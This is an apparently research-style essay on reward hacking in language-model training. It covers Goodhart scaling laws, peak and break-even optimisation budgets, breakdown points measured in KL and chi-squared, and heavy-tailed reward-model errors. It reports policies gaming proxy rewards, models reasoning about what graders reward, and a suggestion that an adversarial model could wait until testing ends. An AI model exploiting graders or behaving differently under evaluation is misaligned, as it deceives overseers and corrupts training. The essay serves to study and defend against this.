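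Aouad and colleagues also ran experiments with noisy labels. They drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, which usually but not always picks the better answer, and 33.6% of the 300,000 labels differed from the clean ones. Unlike uniform random flips, these changes fall mostly on pairs of similar quality. The √log M curve still fitted well, with R² between 0.947 and 0.963, although log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. These R² values measure how well the curve's shape fits, not how much the noise lowered the gold reward.

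All the fits concern the height of the peak, but the rule for the KL budget concerns its location. The best-of-n formula links the two, since the height at the peak equals a·d/2. If a stayed the same with more data, a height growing like √log M would mean a peak budget growing like log M. Gao and colleagues saw no clean pattern in how a changes with data, so the budget rule is plausible but untested.

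### Finding the peak for one reward model

A developer with a particular reward model needs a number, and the constants in a scaling law don't supply it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* offers a way to calculate the hacking threshold, which for best-of-n is the peak budget expressed as a number of draws. Let u be an answer's percentile by proxy reward, from 0 to 1, and r(u) the average gold reward of answers at that percentile. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

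R(n) = ∫ r(u)·n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1

and it stops changing where

∫ r(u)·(1 + n·log u)·u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n·log u is positive only for roughly the top 1/n of answers, or the top 1% at n = 100. An extra draw helps as long as these answers are sufficiently better than those below them.

Suppose gold reward equals the proxy percentile up to the 95th and is zero above it. Gold reward then peaks at n = 4 and drops below the base policy's level at n = 14. If it is zero only for the top 1%, it peaks at about n = 10 and drops below the base level at n = 69. The KL at which gold reward drops below the base level is 2.7 times the KL at the peak in the first case and 2.3 times in the second. The factor of 4 is therefore specific to the curves that Gao and colleagues measured.

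There need not be a threshold at all. The paper lists four patterns as optimisation increases:

- gold reward keeps rising;
- it rises and then falls, so there is a hacking threshold;
- it falls and then rises, which the paper calls "reward grokking";
- it falls from the start, and the best choice is the base policy.

One theorem in the paper is too strong. It states that, under best-of-n, no other pattern is possible for any gold reward that is bounded and never negative. Suppose gold reward is 1 between the 50th and 90th percentiles and again between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 elsewhere. The average gold reward is 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.70 at n = 2,500, and it then falls towards zero, so there are two peaks. The theorem does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once. That condition may often roughly hold, but a developer who finds one peak should not assume it is the only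 one.

The paper's method, HedgeTune, estimates r(u) from a sample of answers that have both proxy and gold scores, then solves the equation numerically. The developer needs to collect gold scores only once, and they can come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. For a threshold near n = 1,000, the sample has to include answers in the top 0.1% by proxy score. It will contain few of these unless the developer draws many answers and gets gold scores for the ones with the highest proxy scores.

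The experiments used small proxy reward models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with 25% label noise. Each proxy scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell as n increased, tuning n recovered the peak. So did *soft best-of-n*, which draws an answer from the n candidates with probability proportional to exp(λ × proxy reward) instead of always taking the top one. In an artificial test where the proxy was wrong only on the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ gave about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

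### Stories, robots and legal questions

Experiments from 2026 in other domains show several of these patterns. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were judges, language models that read two stories and pick the better one. Only some of the judges reasoned before answering. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, served as the gold standard. The paper reports results as Elo ratings, which are scores calculated from wins and losses, as in chess.

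A policy trained with a reasoning judge, both of 4 billion parameters, reached a peak true reward of 803 but ended training at 501. A policy trained with an untrained version of the same judge ended at 542. Choosing a reward model by peak true reward would therefore give a different answer from choosing by the final result. Across eight pairings of policy and judge, policies lost an average of 130 points after their peak with reasoning judges and 60 with the other judges.

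Policy size affected when the true reward peaked, unlike in the 2022 result. Under the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the true reward peaked near the end of about 460 training steps for the two smallest policies, at about step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy and at about step 130 for the 8-billion one. Gao and colleagues compared peaks by KL instead of by steps. This could explain the disagreement if a larger policy's KL rose faster, since it would then peak at the same KL in fewer steps, but KL rose more slowly in their larger policy. The disagreement may instead come from the task or the type of reward model.

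In robot control, the proxy can be a simulator that predicts what each action would do. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot sample up to 75 short action sequences at a time and carry out the one with the best predicted result. They deliberately added errors to the predictions. When the predicted arm responded too strongly to commands, the robot safely completed the hardest tasks near human hands in 82% of runs with 30 candidates, but in 70% with 75. The difference is six runs out of 50, and they chose this group because it showed the effect, so chance may account for part of the drop.

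Averaged over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, safe completion still rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75. With accurate predictions, it rose to 49.8%. So an average can keep improving while some tasks are well past their peak.

A better-controlled comparison reused the same saved situations and candidates, and always chose the most promising action that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of unsafe actions chosen rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Filtering on predicted safety can't remove these actions, because the simulator wrongly predicted that they were safe. With 75 candidates, soft selection raised safe completion from about 48% to between 52% and 53% under the two kinds of error in the robot's movement, but by only about one percentage point when the errors were in the positions of objects.

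A proxy unrelated to the task can lower the true reward immediately. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding only citations, legal jargon and length. Accuracy fell from 50%, the chance level, to 7.2%. On a smaller test set, it fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476, with no sign of an initial rise.

The share of the model's replies that contained a yes or no in the required form fell from 90% before training to 10.9% afterwards. Training had lengthened the replies to the limit of 256 tokens (word pieces), and the answer was supposed to come last, so many answers may have been cut off. The experiment is an extreme case, with one training run and a proxy built by hand to ignore correctness, so it provides little evidence about how much optimisation learned reward models can withstand.

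### Faulty rewards in frontier training

In a harmless but well-documented case, a reward signal used to train ChatGPT favoured words for mythical creatures, and the models learned to use them more often, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, citing OpenAI's figures, reports that mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. The signal belonged to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes.

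OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor even though it never had the personality. Stopping training when the true reward peaked would have required tracking how often the model mentioned goblins.

Models may also learn what a reward model favours. In 2026, OpenAI reported on its alignment blog that partly trained versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what their grader will reward, without any special prompting. Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might break down once models could deliberately manipulate a proxy. A policy that drifts towards a reward model's errors should produce a fairly smooth curve, but one that works out an exploit might change abruptly. If so, a curve fitted to early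 training would be a poor guide to where the peak lies.

### What a synthetic gold model leaves out

Nearly all these curves use a model instead of people to score the true reward, and that model also makes errors. If it shares some errors with the proxy, its score keeps rising while the policy exploits them, and the measured peak comes later than the true peak. Gao and colleagues raised the possibility that their reward models' errors were correlated.

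In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, the gold judge and the proxies all came from the same family of models, and the proxies learned from the gold judge's labels. The gold judge agreed with readers' votes on 79% of pairs of human-written stories, but nobody compared its judgements with people's on the stories that the optimised policies wrote. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy at its peak shared the same opening line.

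Raychev and colleagues also used a different, much larger judge to compare some of these peak stories. The gold judge had rated policies trained with quick-answering judges above those trained with reasoning judges, by 135 points in one setting and 269 in another. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons. The second judge preferred the same policies in 17 of 40 comparisons and 25 of 40, respectively. The samples are small and the second judge is also a model, but part of the advantage may have been specific to the gold judge.

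Even a gold model that predicted human labels perfectly would reproduce people's mistakes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, trained on human judgements of video clips, that learned only to appear to grasp a ball. The raters approved, so a gold model trained on their labels would also have scored the hand highly, and the score would have kept rising as the false grasp became more convincing.

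## Defining a breakdown point in units of optimisation

The peak and break-even budgets describe what one optimiser did to one reward model. A breakdown point is a stronger measure because it covers every way of corrupting the data up to a given share. To define one for a trained reward model, we can replace the share of corrupted data with the amount of optimisation, and the corrupted sample with the optimised policy.

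Nobody seems to have published a breakdown point in units of optimisation, so the following definition is an adaptation of Donoho and Huber's. Let J(π) be the average gold reward of a policy π and Ĵ(π) its average proxy reward. Let π₀ be the base policy and Π(b) the set of policies that a budget b allows, where b counts nats, draws or some other stated unit. The breakdown point for a loss of δ is then

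B(δ) = inf{ b : some π in Π(b) has Ĵ(π) > Ĵ(π₀) and J(π) ≤ J(π₀) − δ }

The breakdown point for a loss δ is the smallest optimisation budget that allows some policy to gain proxy reward while its gold reward falls by δ. Like the breakdown function for rankings, this definition gives a threshold for every size of loss.

The closest published definition leaves out the proxy. Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, define the *stability* of a system as the smallest shift in its environment, in KL divergence, that worsens its average performance past a chosen threshold. Their measure is meant for changing conditions, such as a classifier being used on different patients in later years, and they distinguish it from the breakdown point, which concerns outliers in a sample. It is still a lower bound on B(δ), because requiring a policy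 to gain proxy reward as well leaves fewer policies to choose from. If gold reward under the base policy is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, lowering its average by δ takes at least δ²/2 nats, whatever the reward model, so a drop of one point takes at least half a nat and a drop of two points at least two nats.

Two related measures also don't involve an optimiser. *The s-value* (2021) gives the smallest distribution shift, measured by KL divergence, that reverses the sign of a statistical finding. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) measures the smallest combination of corrupted observations and population shift that causes a given failure, such as raising a classifier's error rate from 1% to 30%.

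B(δ) describes a reward model's robustness less neatly than a breakdown point of 1/2 describes the median's, because none of these four premises holds completely: the optimiser acts as an adversary, optimisation pressure has a common unit, people can agree on what counts as failure, and the tolerance depends only on the reward model.

### One trick answer in ten thousand

Suppose one in every 10,000 answers from the base policy contains a trick that earns a higher proxy score than any ordinary answer. Best-of-n returns a trick answer whenever its n draws include at least one, which happens with probability

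1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n

This probability reaches one half at n = log 2 / 0.0001, or about 6,931. For that n, the usual formula gives a KL divergence of log 6,931 − 1, or 7.84 nats.

A policy built for the purpose can give trick answers half the time for half as much KL. Let ε be the base policy's chance of a trick answer and q the new policy's. The divergence splits into three parts:

KL = [q log(q/ε) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − ε))] + q·KL(among trick answers) + (1 − q)·KL(among ordinary answers)

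The last two parts are zero if the policy keeps the base policy's relative probabilities within each group. With q = 1/2, the bracket is 4.26 − 0.35 = 3.91 nats, which is the minimum for any policy with q = 1/2.

At n = 6,931, best-of-n has the same 3.91 nats in the bracket. Nearly all of its other 3.93 nats comes from the half of cases in which no trick answer turns up and it returns the best of 6,931 ordinary answers. If the reward model is right about ordinary answers, this part of the KL only improves the output. Two policies can therefore carry the same risk even though their KLs differ by almost four nats, and in this case the policy with the higher KL is better.

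A trick's rarity protects much less against the purpose-built policy than against best-of-n. If the trick were ten times rarer, best-of-n would need ten times as many draws, but the purpose-built policy would need only 1.15 more nats. Rarity also makes the trick hard to notice in advance, since a sample of 1,000 base-policy answers has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. Similarly, Namkoong and colleagues prove that stability becomes harder to estimate as the threshold moves further into the tail.

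### Capping how much likelier anything becomes

Best-of-n multiplies the probability of any event by at most n, however bad the reward model is. A KL limit doesn't give this guarantee. The bound holds because if the returned answer has some property, at least one of the n draws had it, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance for a single draw. Average harm also grows by at most a factor of n, provided harm is never negative.

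With n = 135, best-of-n is 3.9 nats from the base policy and returns a trick answer about 1.3% of the time. The purpose-built policy is the same distance from the base policy but returns a trick answer 50% of the time. That makes trick answers 5,000 times more likely than under the base policy, an increase that best-of-n needs n to be at least 5,000 to match.

Jessica Taylor, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a type of AI agent around this kind of limit in a 2016 workshop paper. A *quantilizer* ranks possible actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top 1/n of the base distribution, which makes each action in that slice n times as likely and rules out the rest. No policy can get a higher average proxy reward without making some action more than n times as likely, because the quantilizer puts as much probability as that cap allows on the best-scoring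 actions. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the motivating example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings regardless of whether it causes a crash.

In the 1-in-10,000 example, a quantilizer with n = 5,000 gives trick answers half the time, since they make up half of the top slice. At n = 10,000 it gives only trick answers, while best-of-n still gives ordinary answers 37% of the time.

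*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the appeal with a heap of apples, one of them rotten. Someone who picks at random is very likely safe, while someone who searches hard for an extreme apple may end up choosing only among bad ones. It also points out the difficulty of finding a trustworthy base distribution. If one answer in a hundred is already harmful, the cap is worthless from n = 100 upwards. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) objects to limited optimisation in general because it restricts good plans as much as bad ones, and predicts that the loss of performance will be too great for the method to be worthwhile.

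The cap also multiplies across steps, so a system that picks among seven continuations at each of ten steps can make a complete answer up to 7¹⁰ (about 280 million) times more likely.

### Errors in the scores

A result about this kind of step-by-step text generation comes closest to treating reward hacking as contamination. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary change every candidate's score by up to e. It proves that the adversary can overturn a rule that picks the top score once e exceeds half the gap between the best two candidates. In the proof, the adversary lowers the leader's score by slightly more than half the gap and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. If the top scores are 7.0 and 6.4, errors of just over 0.3 are enough.

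This is a breakdown point, but it is measured in units of score error and is specific to one set of candidates. It also tends to shrink as optimisation increases. If scores are normally distributed, the best two are on average 0.54 standard deviations apart among ten candidates and 0.36 among a hundred.

The theorem measures whether the choice changes, but a change may do no harm. If no score is wrong by more than e, the chosen answer's true score is at most 2e below that of the best candidate, because the scores can overrate the chosen answer by at most e and underrate the best one by at most e. This holds for any number of candidates. Small errors everywhere are therefore fairly harmless, and the trouble in the 1-in-10,000 example comes from a single huge error.

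Karmakar and colleagues also analyse a smoother rule, which compares candidates in pairs and then samples, favouring those that do well. Its choice probabilities can shift by at most an amount proportional to the largest error. With seven candidates, a sampling temperature of 8 and an uncertainty scale of 1, errors of 0.1 can move at most 6% of the probability. The rule is stable partly because it chooses less decisively, and a rule that ignored the scores would be even more stable.

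A second group measures tolerance by how far the reward model itself would have to change. Many reinforcement learning methods make an answer more likely if it scores above the average of a group of sampled answers, and less likely if it scores below. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the smallest change to the weights in the reward model's last layer that would reverse this decision:

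radius = |score − group average score| / distance between the answer's features and the group's average features

An answer that scores 0.5 above average, with features 2 units from the average, has a radius of 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. The training method gives less weight to answers with a small radius. The radius is a sensible measure of how fragile each update is, but an answer with a badly wrong score can still have a large radius.

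### Real optimisers are imperfect adversaries

B(δ) covers every policy within the budget, including policies that no optimiser would ever choose. In the regressional case, with gold reward and noise both normal with variance 1, a policy about one nat away can lower gold reward by 1 and raise the noise by slightly more than 1, so that proxy reward still rises a little. Each shift uses about half a nat. This reward model would therefore rate poorly under the worst-case definition, even though ordinary optimisation never lowers gold reward in this case.

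Real optimisers also tend to find likely exploits before the worst ones. Under a KL penalty of strength τ, an answer's probability in the ideal policy depends on both its base probability p₀ and its proxy reward r, through the sum

log p₀(y) + r(y)/τ

A trick that is a hundred times rarer than another needs a score 4.6τ higher to become equally common. When τ is large, common tricks remain the most likely, and rare ones with extreme scores become more likely than them only as τ shrinks. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through a case with three possible answers, one of which is a hack with a base probability of 2%. The reward correlates positively with true quality under the base policy, but strong optimisation moves the probability onto the hack.

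*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that went wrong without any search for the reward model's worst error. The reward included separate points for searching a lot, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting, and the model learned to collect them. At step 1,000, its reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

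Wahi distinguishes the policies a method can represent from those an optimiser finds, and on that view B(δ) is a lower bound on the observed tolerance. The looseness of the bound depends on the optimiser's strength. *Embedded Agency* suggests that the forms of Goodhart's law appear roughly in order as optimisation increases, with the adversarial form last, and that an adversary has reason to wait until testing is over. A high tolerance measured with a weak optimiser is therefore poor evidence of the tolerance under a strong one.

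### KL, draws and training steps disagree

Researchers have measured optimisation pressure in different ways. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) uses model size, the number of training steps, and the range of actions and observations open to the agent. Wahi warns against ranking methods by KL alone, and gives a counterexample with three equally likely answers. All three are truly worth 0, but the proxy scores the second as 1. One method can move 0.28 nats, but only towards the first answer. Another can move only 0.013 nats, but because it moves towards the second answer, it can produce the larger error, 0.40 against 0.33.

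Experiments also suggest that distance from the starting policy is not enough to predict poor performance. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy with a KL penalty ended 9.2 nats from its starting point and beat human-written answers 40.2% of the time. Without the penalty, it ended 192.6 nats away and won 7.2% of the time. However, policies trained on a deliberately cautious reward model also moved a long way and still performed well.

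For rare and serious failures, the probability ratio seems a better unit than KL, because a cap on the ratio limits how much more likely any event can become. Best-of-n and quantilizers have a known cap by construction, but nobody can check the largest ratio over all possible texts for a policy trained with reinforcement learning. Developers can at least estimate KL from samples, because it is an average.

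### Where failure begins

A policy just past the peak can still be much better than the base policy, so the peak does not mark a collapse. Calling the peak a breakdown point would be like calling an estimator broken as soon as contamination starts to increase its error.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) offer a more principled way to place the line. They define two baselines for an agent. The first is the best value it can achieve with a policy chosen in complete ignorance. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value that results when a very capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They show that, under their conditions, limiting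 the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

For a language model, the base policy is a reasonable stand-in for the harmless baseline, so break-even is the strictest threshold of this kind. Anyone willing to accept some loss before calling it failure can choose a larger δ. The choice matters less when the true reward drops suddenly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* found such a drop in four of nine pairings of task and faulty reward. At a critical level of optimisation power, the proxy reward quickly rose while the true reward quickly fell. In those cases, almost any δ gives nearly the same breakdown point, much as the median's jump makes its breakdown point unambiguous.

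### Dependence on the base policy and the prompts

The figure of 1 in 10,000 depends on the base policy as much as on the reward model. A different base policy might give the same trick answers once in a hundred draws or once in a billion, which would change the tolerance. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) makes a similar point for questions with checkable answers. Whether best-of-n keeps improving or eventually gets worse depends on whether correct or incorrect answers dominate the highest scores, and the policy generates both. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that staying close to a reference policy gives near-optimal results only if that policy, or the proxy, is already good enough.

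The breakdown point also depends on which answers the proxy overrates. In an example with five possible answers, Wahi compares two proxies for the same true reward. One overrates the two rarest answers, and best-of-n raises the true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. With the other, which overrates the most common answer, best-of-n lowers the true reward from the start.

An average over prompts can hide an early breakdown on a few of them. Suppose the trick works on only 1% of prompts but appears in 1% of the answers to them. The overall rate is again 1 in 10,000. On the vulnerable prompts, best-of-n returns a trick answer half the time at n = 69, rather than at the n = 6,931 needed when the trick is equally likely on every prompt. Averaged over all prompts, it returns a trick answer at most 1% of the time, however large n is. Prompts also affect the KL budget that the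 training data can support. In the model that Aouad and colleagues analyse, a tenfold drop in the overlap between the answers relevant to different prompts lowers this budget by about 2.3 nats.

The main evidence against this is that Gao and colleagues' two different-sized policies peaked at almost the same KL. But both came from the same model family and had the same kind of fine-tuning, so their rates of exploitable answers may have been similar.

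A reward model's tolerance depends on the base policy, the prompts and the optimiser, which weakens the analogy with the median. Similarly, the tolerance of a majority vote depends on the winner's lead, and breakdown functions for rankings depend on how the honest voters are distributed. A reward model's tolerance can be useful in the same way if whoever reports it also names the policy, prompts and optimiser.

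### Peak, break-even and worst case

The obvious candidates for the number to report are the peak budget, the break-even budget and the worst case B(δ). To compare them, suppose that the ordinary answers in the 1-in-10,000 example have normally distributed gold reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the proxy scores them correctly. The trick answers have a proxy reward of 6 and a gold reward of −5. "Ideal reinforcement learning" means finding the policy with the highest average proxy reward at each KL distance.

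| Event | Best-of-n | Ideal reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward peaks | n ≈ 390 | 0.7 nats |
| Gold reward returns to the base level | n ≈ 5,500 | 2.5 nats |
| Gold reward falls one point below the base level | n ≈ 7,900 | 3.9 nats |
| Some policy within the same limit could fall that far while gaining proxy reward | n ≈ 910 | 0.7 nats |

In the last row, the limit for best-of-n is the probability cap, so it covers every policy that makes no output more than n times as likely as the base policy does. For reinforcement learning, the limit is the KL distance.

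The peak budget shows when to stop an optimiser, and a developer who can measure gold reward should use it for that, but it doesn't show what happens afterwards. The break-even budget shows how far the same optimiser can go past the peak before gold reward falls below its starting value. Both can change completely with the optimiser. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so raising the trick's score from 6 to 60 would leave its peak and break-even budgets unchanged, whereas ideal reinforcement learning would then exploit the trick almost immediately.

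Of the three candidates, only the worst case works like a classical breakdown point, because it covers every policy within the budget. Under the probability cap, it usefully guarantees that no best-of-n policy with n below 910 can lose a full point, though the true threshold is about nine times higher. Under KL, it is too pessimistic to be useful. The policy that loses a point at 0.7 nats gives trick answers 9% of the time and makes its other answers 0.6 points worse, which cancels nearly all of its gain in proxy reward. The ideal optimiser peaks at almost the same KL, where it is 0.87 points above the base policy.

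The KL version also depends strongly on the tails of the reward model's errors. If the tails are heavy enough, a policy can gain any amount of proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, and B(δ) drops to δ²/2, the lower bound set by the gold reward alone.

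## Error tails and the case of zero tolerance

A reward model's error on an answer is the answer's proxy reward minus its gold reward. How easily a policy can exploit these errors depends on how common very large errors are under the base policy. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than e^(−λt) for every λ > 0. A power law such as 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are *light-tailed*.

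Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when errors are heavy-tailed, any positive KL budget allows unlimited proxy reward with no gain in gold reward. The mean has a similar weakness, since any positive share of outliers can shift it by an unlimited amount.

### Twenty points for almost no KL

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for every t above 1. The average error is then 2, and errors above t average 2t. Now take a policy that gives answers with errors above t a total probability of 10/t, and otherwise keeps the base policy's relative probabilities. These answers add 10/t × 2t = 20 to the average error, whatever t is. The policy's KL divergence is

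(10/t)·log(10t) + (1 − 10/t)·log[(1 − 10/t) / (1 − 1/t²)]

The KL is 0.082 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 nats at t = 1,000,000. Replacing the 10 with a larger number gives a larger gain, and the KL still shrinks to zero as t grows. Best-of-n can't exploit the tail with so little KL, because it can't make any output more than n times as likely. It needs n = 154, or 4.0 nats, to raise the average error by 20.

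Whether a tail counts as heavy depends on how much KL it takes to raise the average error by one point. Raising the probability of errors above t to some small p adds at least about p·t to the average error and requires at most about p·log(1/F(t)) nats, where F(t) is their probability under the base policy. The KL per point is therefore at most log(1/F(t))/t nats. For the power law this bound is 2·log(t)/t, which tends to zero. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 it is 1 at every t, and for a normal distribution it grows with t. The smallest KL that raises the average error by 20 is 17 nats for that exponential distribution and 200 nats for a standard normal one.

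### What the theorems establish

The first theorem in *Catastrophic Goodhart* extends this construction to every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. The second is the converse. If errors are light-tailed, the average of exp(λ × error) under the base policy is finite for some positive λ, and the inequality behind the √(2K) limit on normally distributed rewards gives

average error under the new policy ≤ [K + log(average of exp(λ × error) under the base policy)] / λ

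For light tails, a finite KL budget K allows only a finite increase in the average error. So if breakdown means that the average error can grow without limit, the breakdown point is zero nats for heavy tails and infinite for light ones.

The third theorem extends the result to language models. Because each token only adds to the text and the reward depends only on the finished text, there is always a token-by-token policy that produces the required distribution of complete answers.

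If gold reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL budget can't change it much, even while proxy reward grows without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, although the resulting policy is about as good as the base policy. The tolerance is zero only in the sense that, at any positive KL budget, proxy reward can rise without any gain in gold reward.

The fourth theorem states that weakening the KL penalty sends gold reward to infinity if gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit. The printed proof is circular, because its last step assumes that gold reward tends to infinity, but a short argument works for errors with tails lighter than any exponential. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's probability by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(gold/β) × exp(error/β). Because gold reward and error are independent,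 the second factor does not affect the distribution of gold reward. Gold reward therefore rises towards its maximum as β falls, just as it would with a perfect reward model.

The theorem as stated fails for exponential errors, which it claims to cover. Suppose gold reward is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1. For β > 1, the best policy's average gold reward is 1/β, which approaches 1 as β falls to 1. For β ≤ 1 there is no best policy, because a policy can always gain more proxy reward from errors than it loses to the penalty.

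The last two theorems replace the KL penalty with a cut-off that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds t, and they assume that error and gold reward are independent. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of gold reward, average gold reward returns to its base level as t grows, because a very high proxy reward most likely comes from a very large error on an otherwise ordinary answer. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential, average gold reward grows without limit as t grows.

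The 2026 paper *Whether or Where?* gives a formula for how fast the gain from best-of-n shrinks when the reward model's error has a heavy tail. Suppose half the base policy's answers are right, and the reward model adds independent noise with a 1/t² tail. The formula then gives a gain in accuracy of about 0.66/√n for large n, or 6.6 percentage points at n = 100 and 0.7 at n = 10,000. Accuracy falls back towards 50% as n grows but stays above it, so best-of-n never reaches its break-even budget.

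### Chi-squared divergence as the unit

The *chi-squared divergence* measures the same shift in policy quite differently. Let w be an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. Then

χ² = average of (w − 1)², over outputs drawn from the base policy

Making a one-in-a-million group of answers 10,000 times as likely gives a χ² of about 100, because the ratio is squared. The table applies the policy from the example, with probability 10/t above t, to two power laws:

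| Probability of an error above t | t | Gain in average error | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 20 | 0.082 | 100 |
| 1/t² | 1,000,000 | 20 | 0.00015 | 100 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1/t³ | 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.00029 | 100 million |

Measured in KL, both reward models have zero tolerance. Measured in χ², the exploit never becomes cheap.

The reason is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Since w averages 1 under the base policy, the change in average error equals the base-policy average of (w − 1) × (error − mean error). The inequality limits this to

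change in average error ≤ σ·√χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the error under the base policy. A χ² budget therefore limits the damage whenever σ is finite. In the 1/t³ case σ² is 0.75, so no policy can add 15 points with a χ² below 300. For best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so best-of-100 can raise the average error by at most 7.0 standard deviations.

The 1/t² law has infinite variance, so it falls just outside this guarantee and its tolerance is zero in χ² as well. But a policy that adds 20 points with a χ² of 1 has to draw on errors as large as about 10^88, so the failure is only theoretical.

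Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base a definition of reward hacking on this kind of bound. They call a reward a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy, and say hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's level. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as people drive as usual.

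Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the guarantee. If a policy raises proxy reward by g standard deviations, then, also in standard deviations,

gain in gold reward ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − g²)

We can see why by splitting gold reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by r·g. The remainder has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), and Cauchy-Schwarz limits how far it can fall. Changes in probability that are linear in the proxy can't affect the remainder, which is why g² is subtracted from χ². A policy that reweights answers linearly by proxy reward has χ² = g², so its gold reward rises by exactly r·g, whatever the shape of the tails. But such a policy can raise proxy reward only by a limited amount, because no answer's probability can fall below zero.

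For best-of-n, the bound gives the correlation a reward model needs before selection is guaranteed to do no harm. With normally distributed proxy scores:

| n | Correlation that rules out a loss of gold reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 1,000 | 0.989 |

These are worst-case figures, and a reward model with a lower correlation may do no harm. The guarantee also requires the base policy to give some probability to everything the new policy does, because a correlation measured on the base policy's behaviour places no limit on the error for behaviour it never produces.

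Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL penalties in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood glucose regulation, and in RLHF. The χ² penalty tended to be less sensitive to its strength and often led to a higher true reward. They recommend applying the penalty to all the situations a policy reaches, rather than to its choice of action in each.

Another experiment, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect of the tail by raising a small reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. This makes extreme scores far more extreme without changing the ranking of answers. The researchers then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on these scores and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. Gold reward rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty,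 but rose and levelled off with Rényi divergences, a family that includes a version of χ² and tends to KL at one end.

The comparison somewhat favours the Rényi penalties. Every run used the same penalty coefficient, and a Rényi divergence of higher order is never smaller than KL for the same policy, so the Rényi runs also had a stronger penalty.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions, and applied the *Hill estimator*, which infers a power law's exponent from the largest values and should stabilise if the tail is heavy. Pythia's scores for random text and Starling's for Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's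 scores for random text were ambiguous, with one outlier and a tail heavier than a normal distribution's.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring token strings with an algorithm designed for attacking chatbots. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this string 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only 0.019 points. That is about 700 nats per point, whereas a heavy tail would allow large gains with little divergence.

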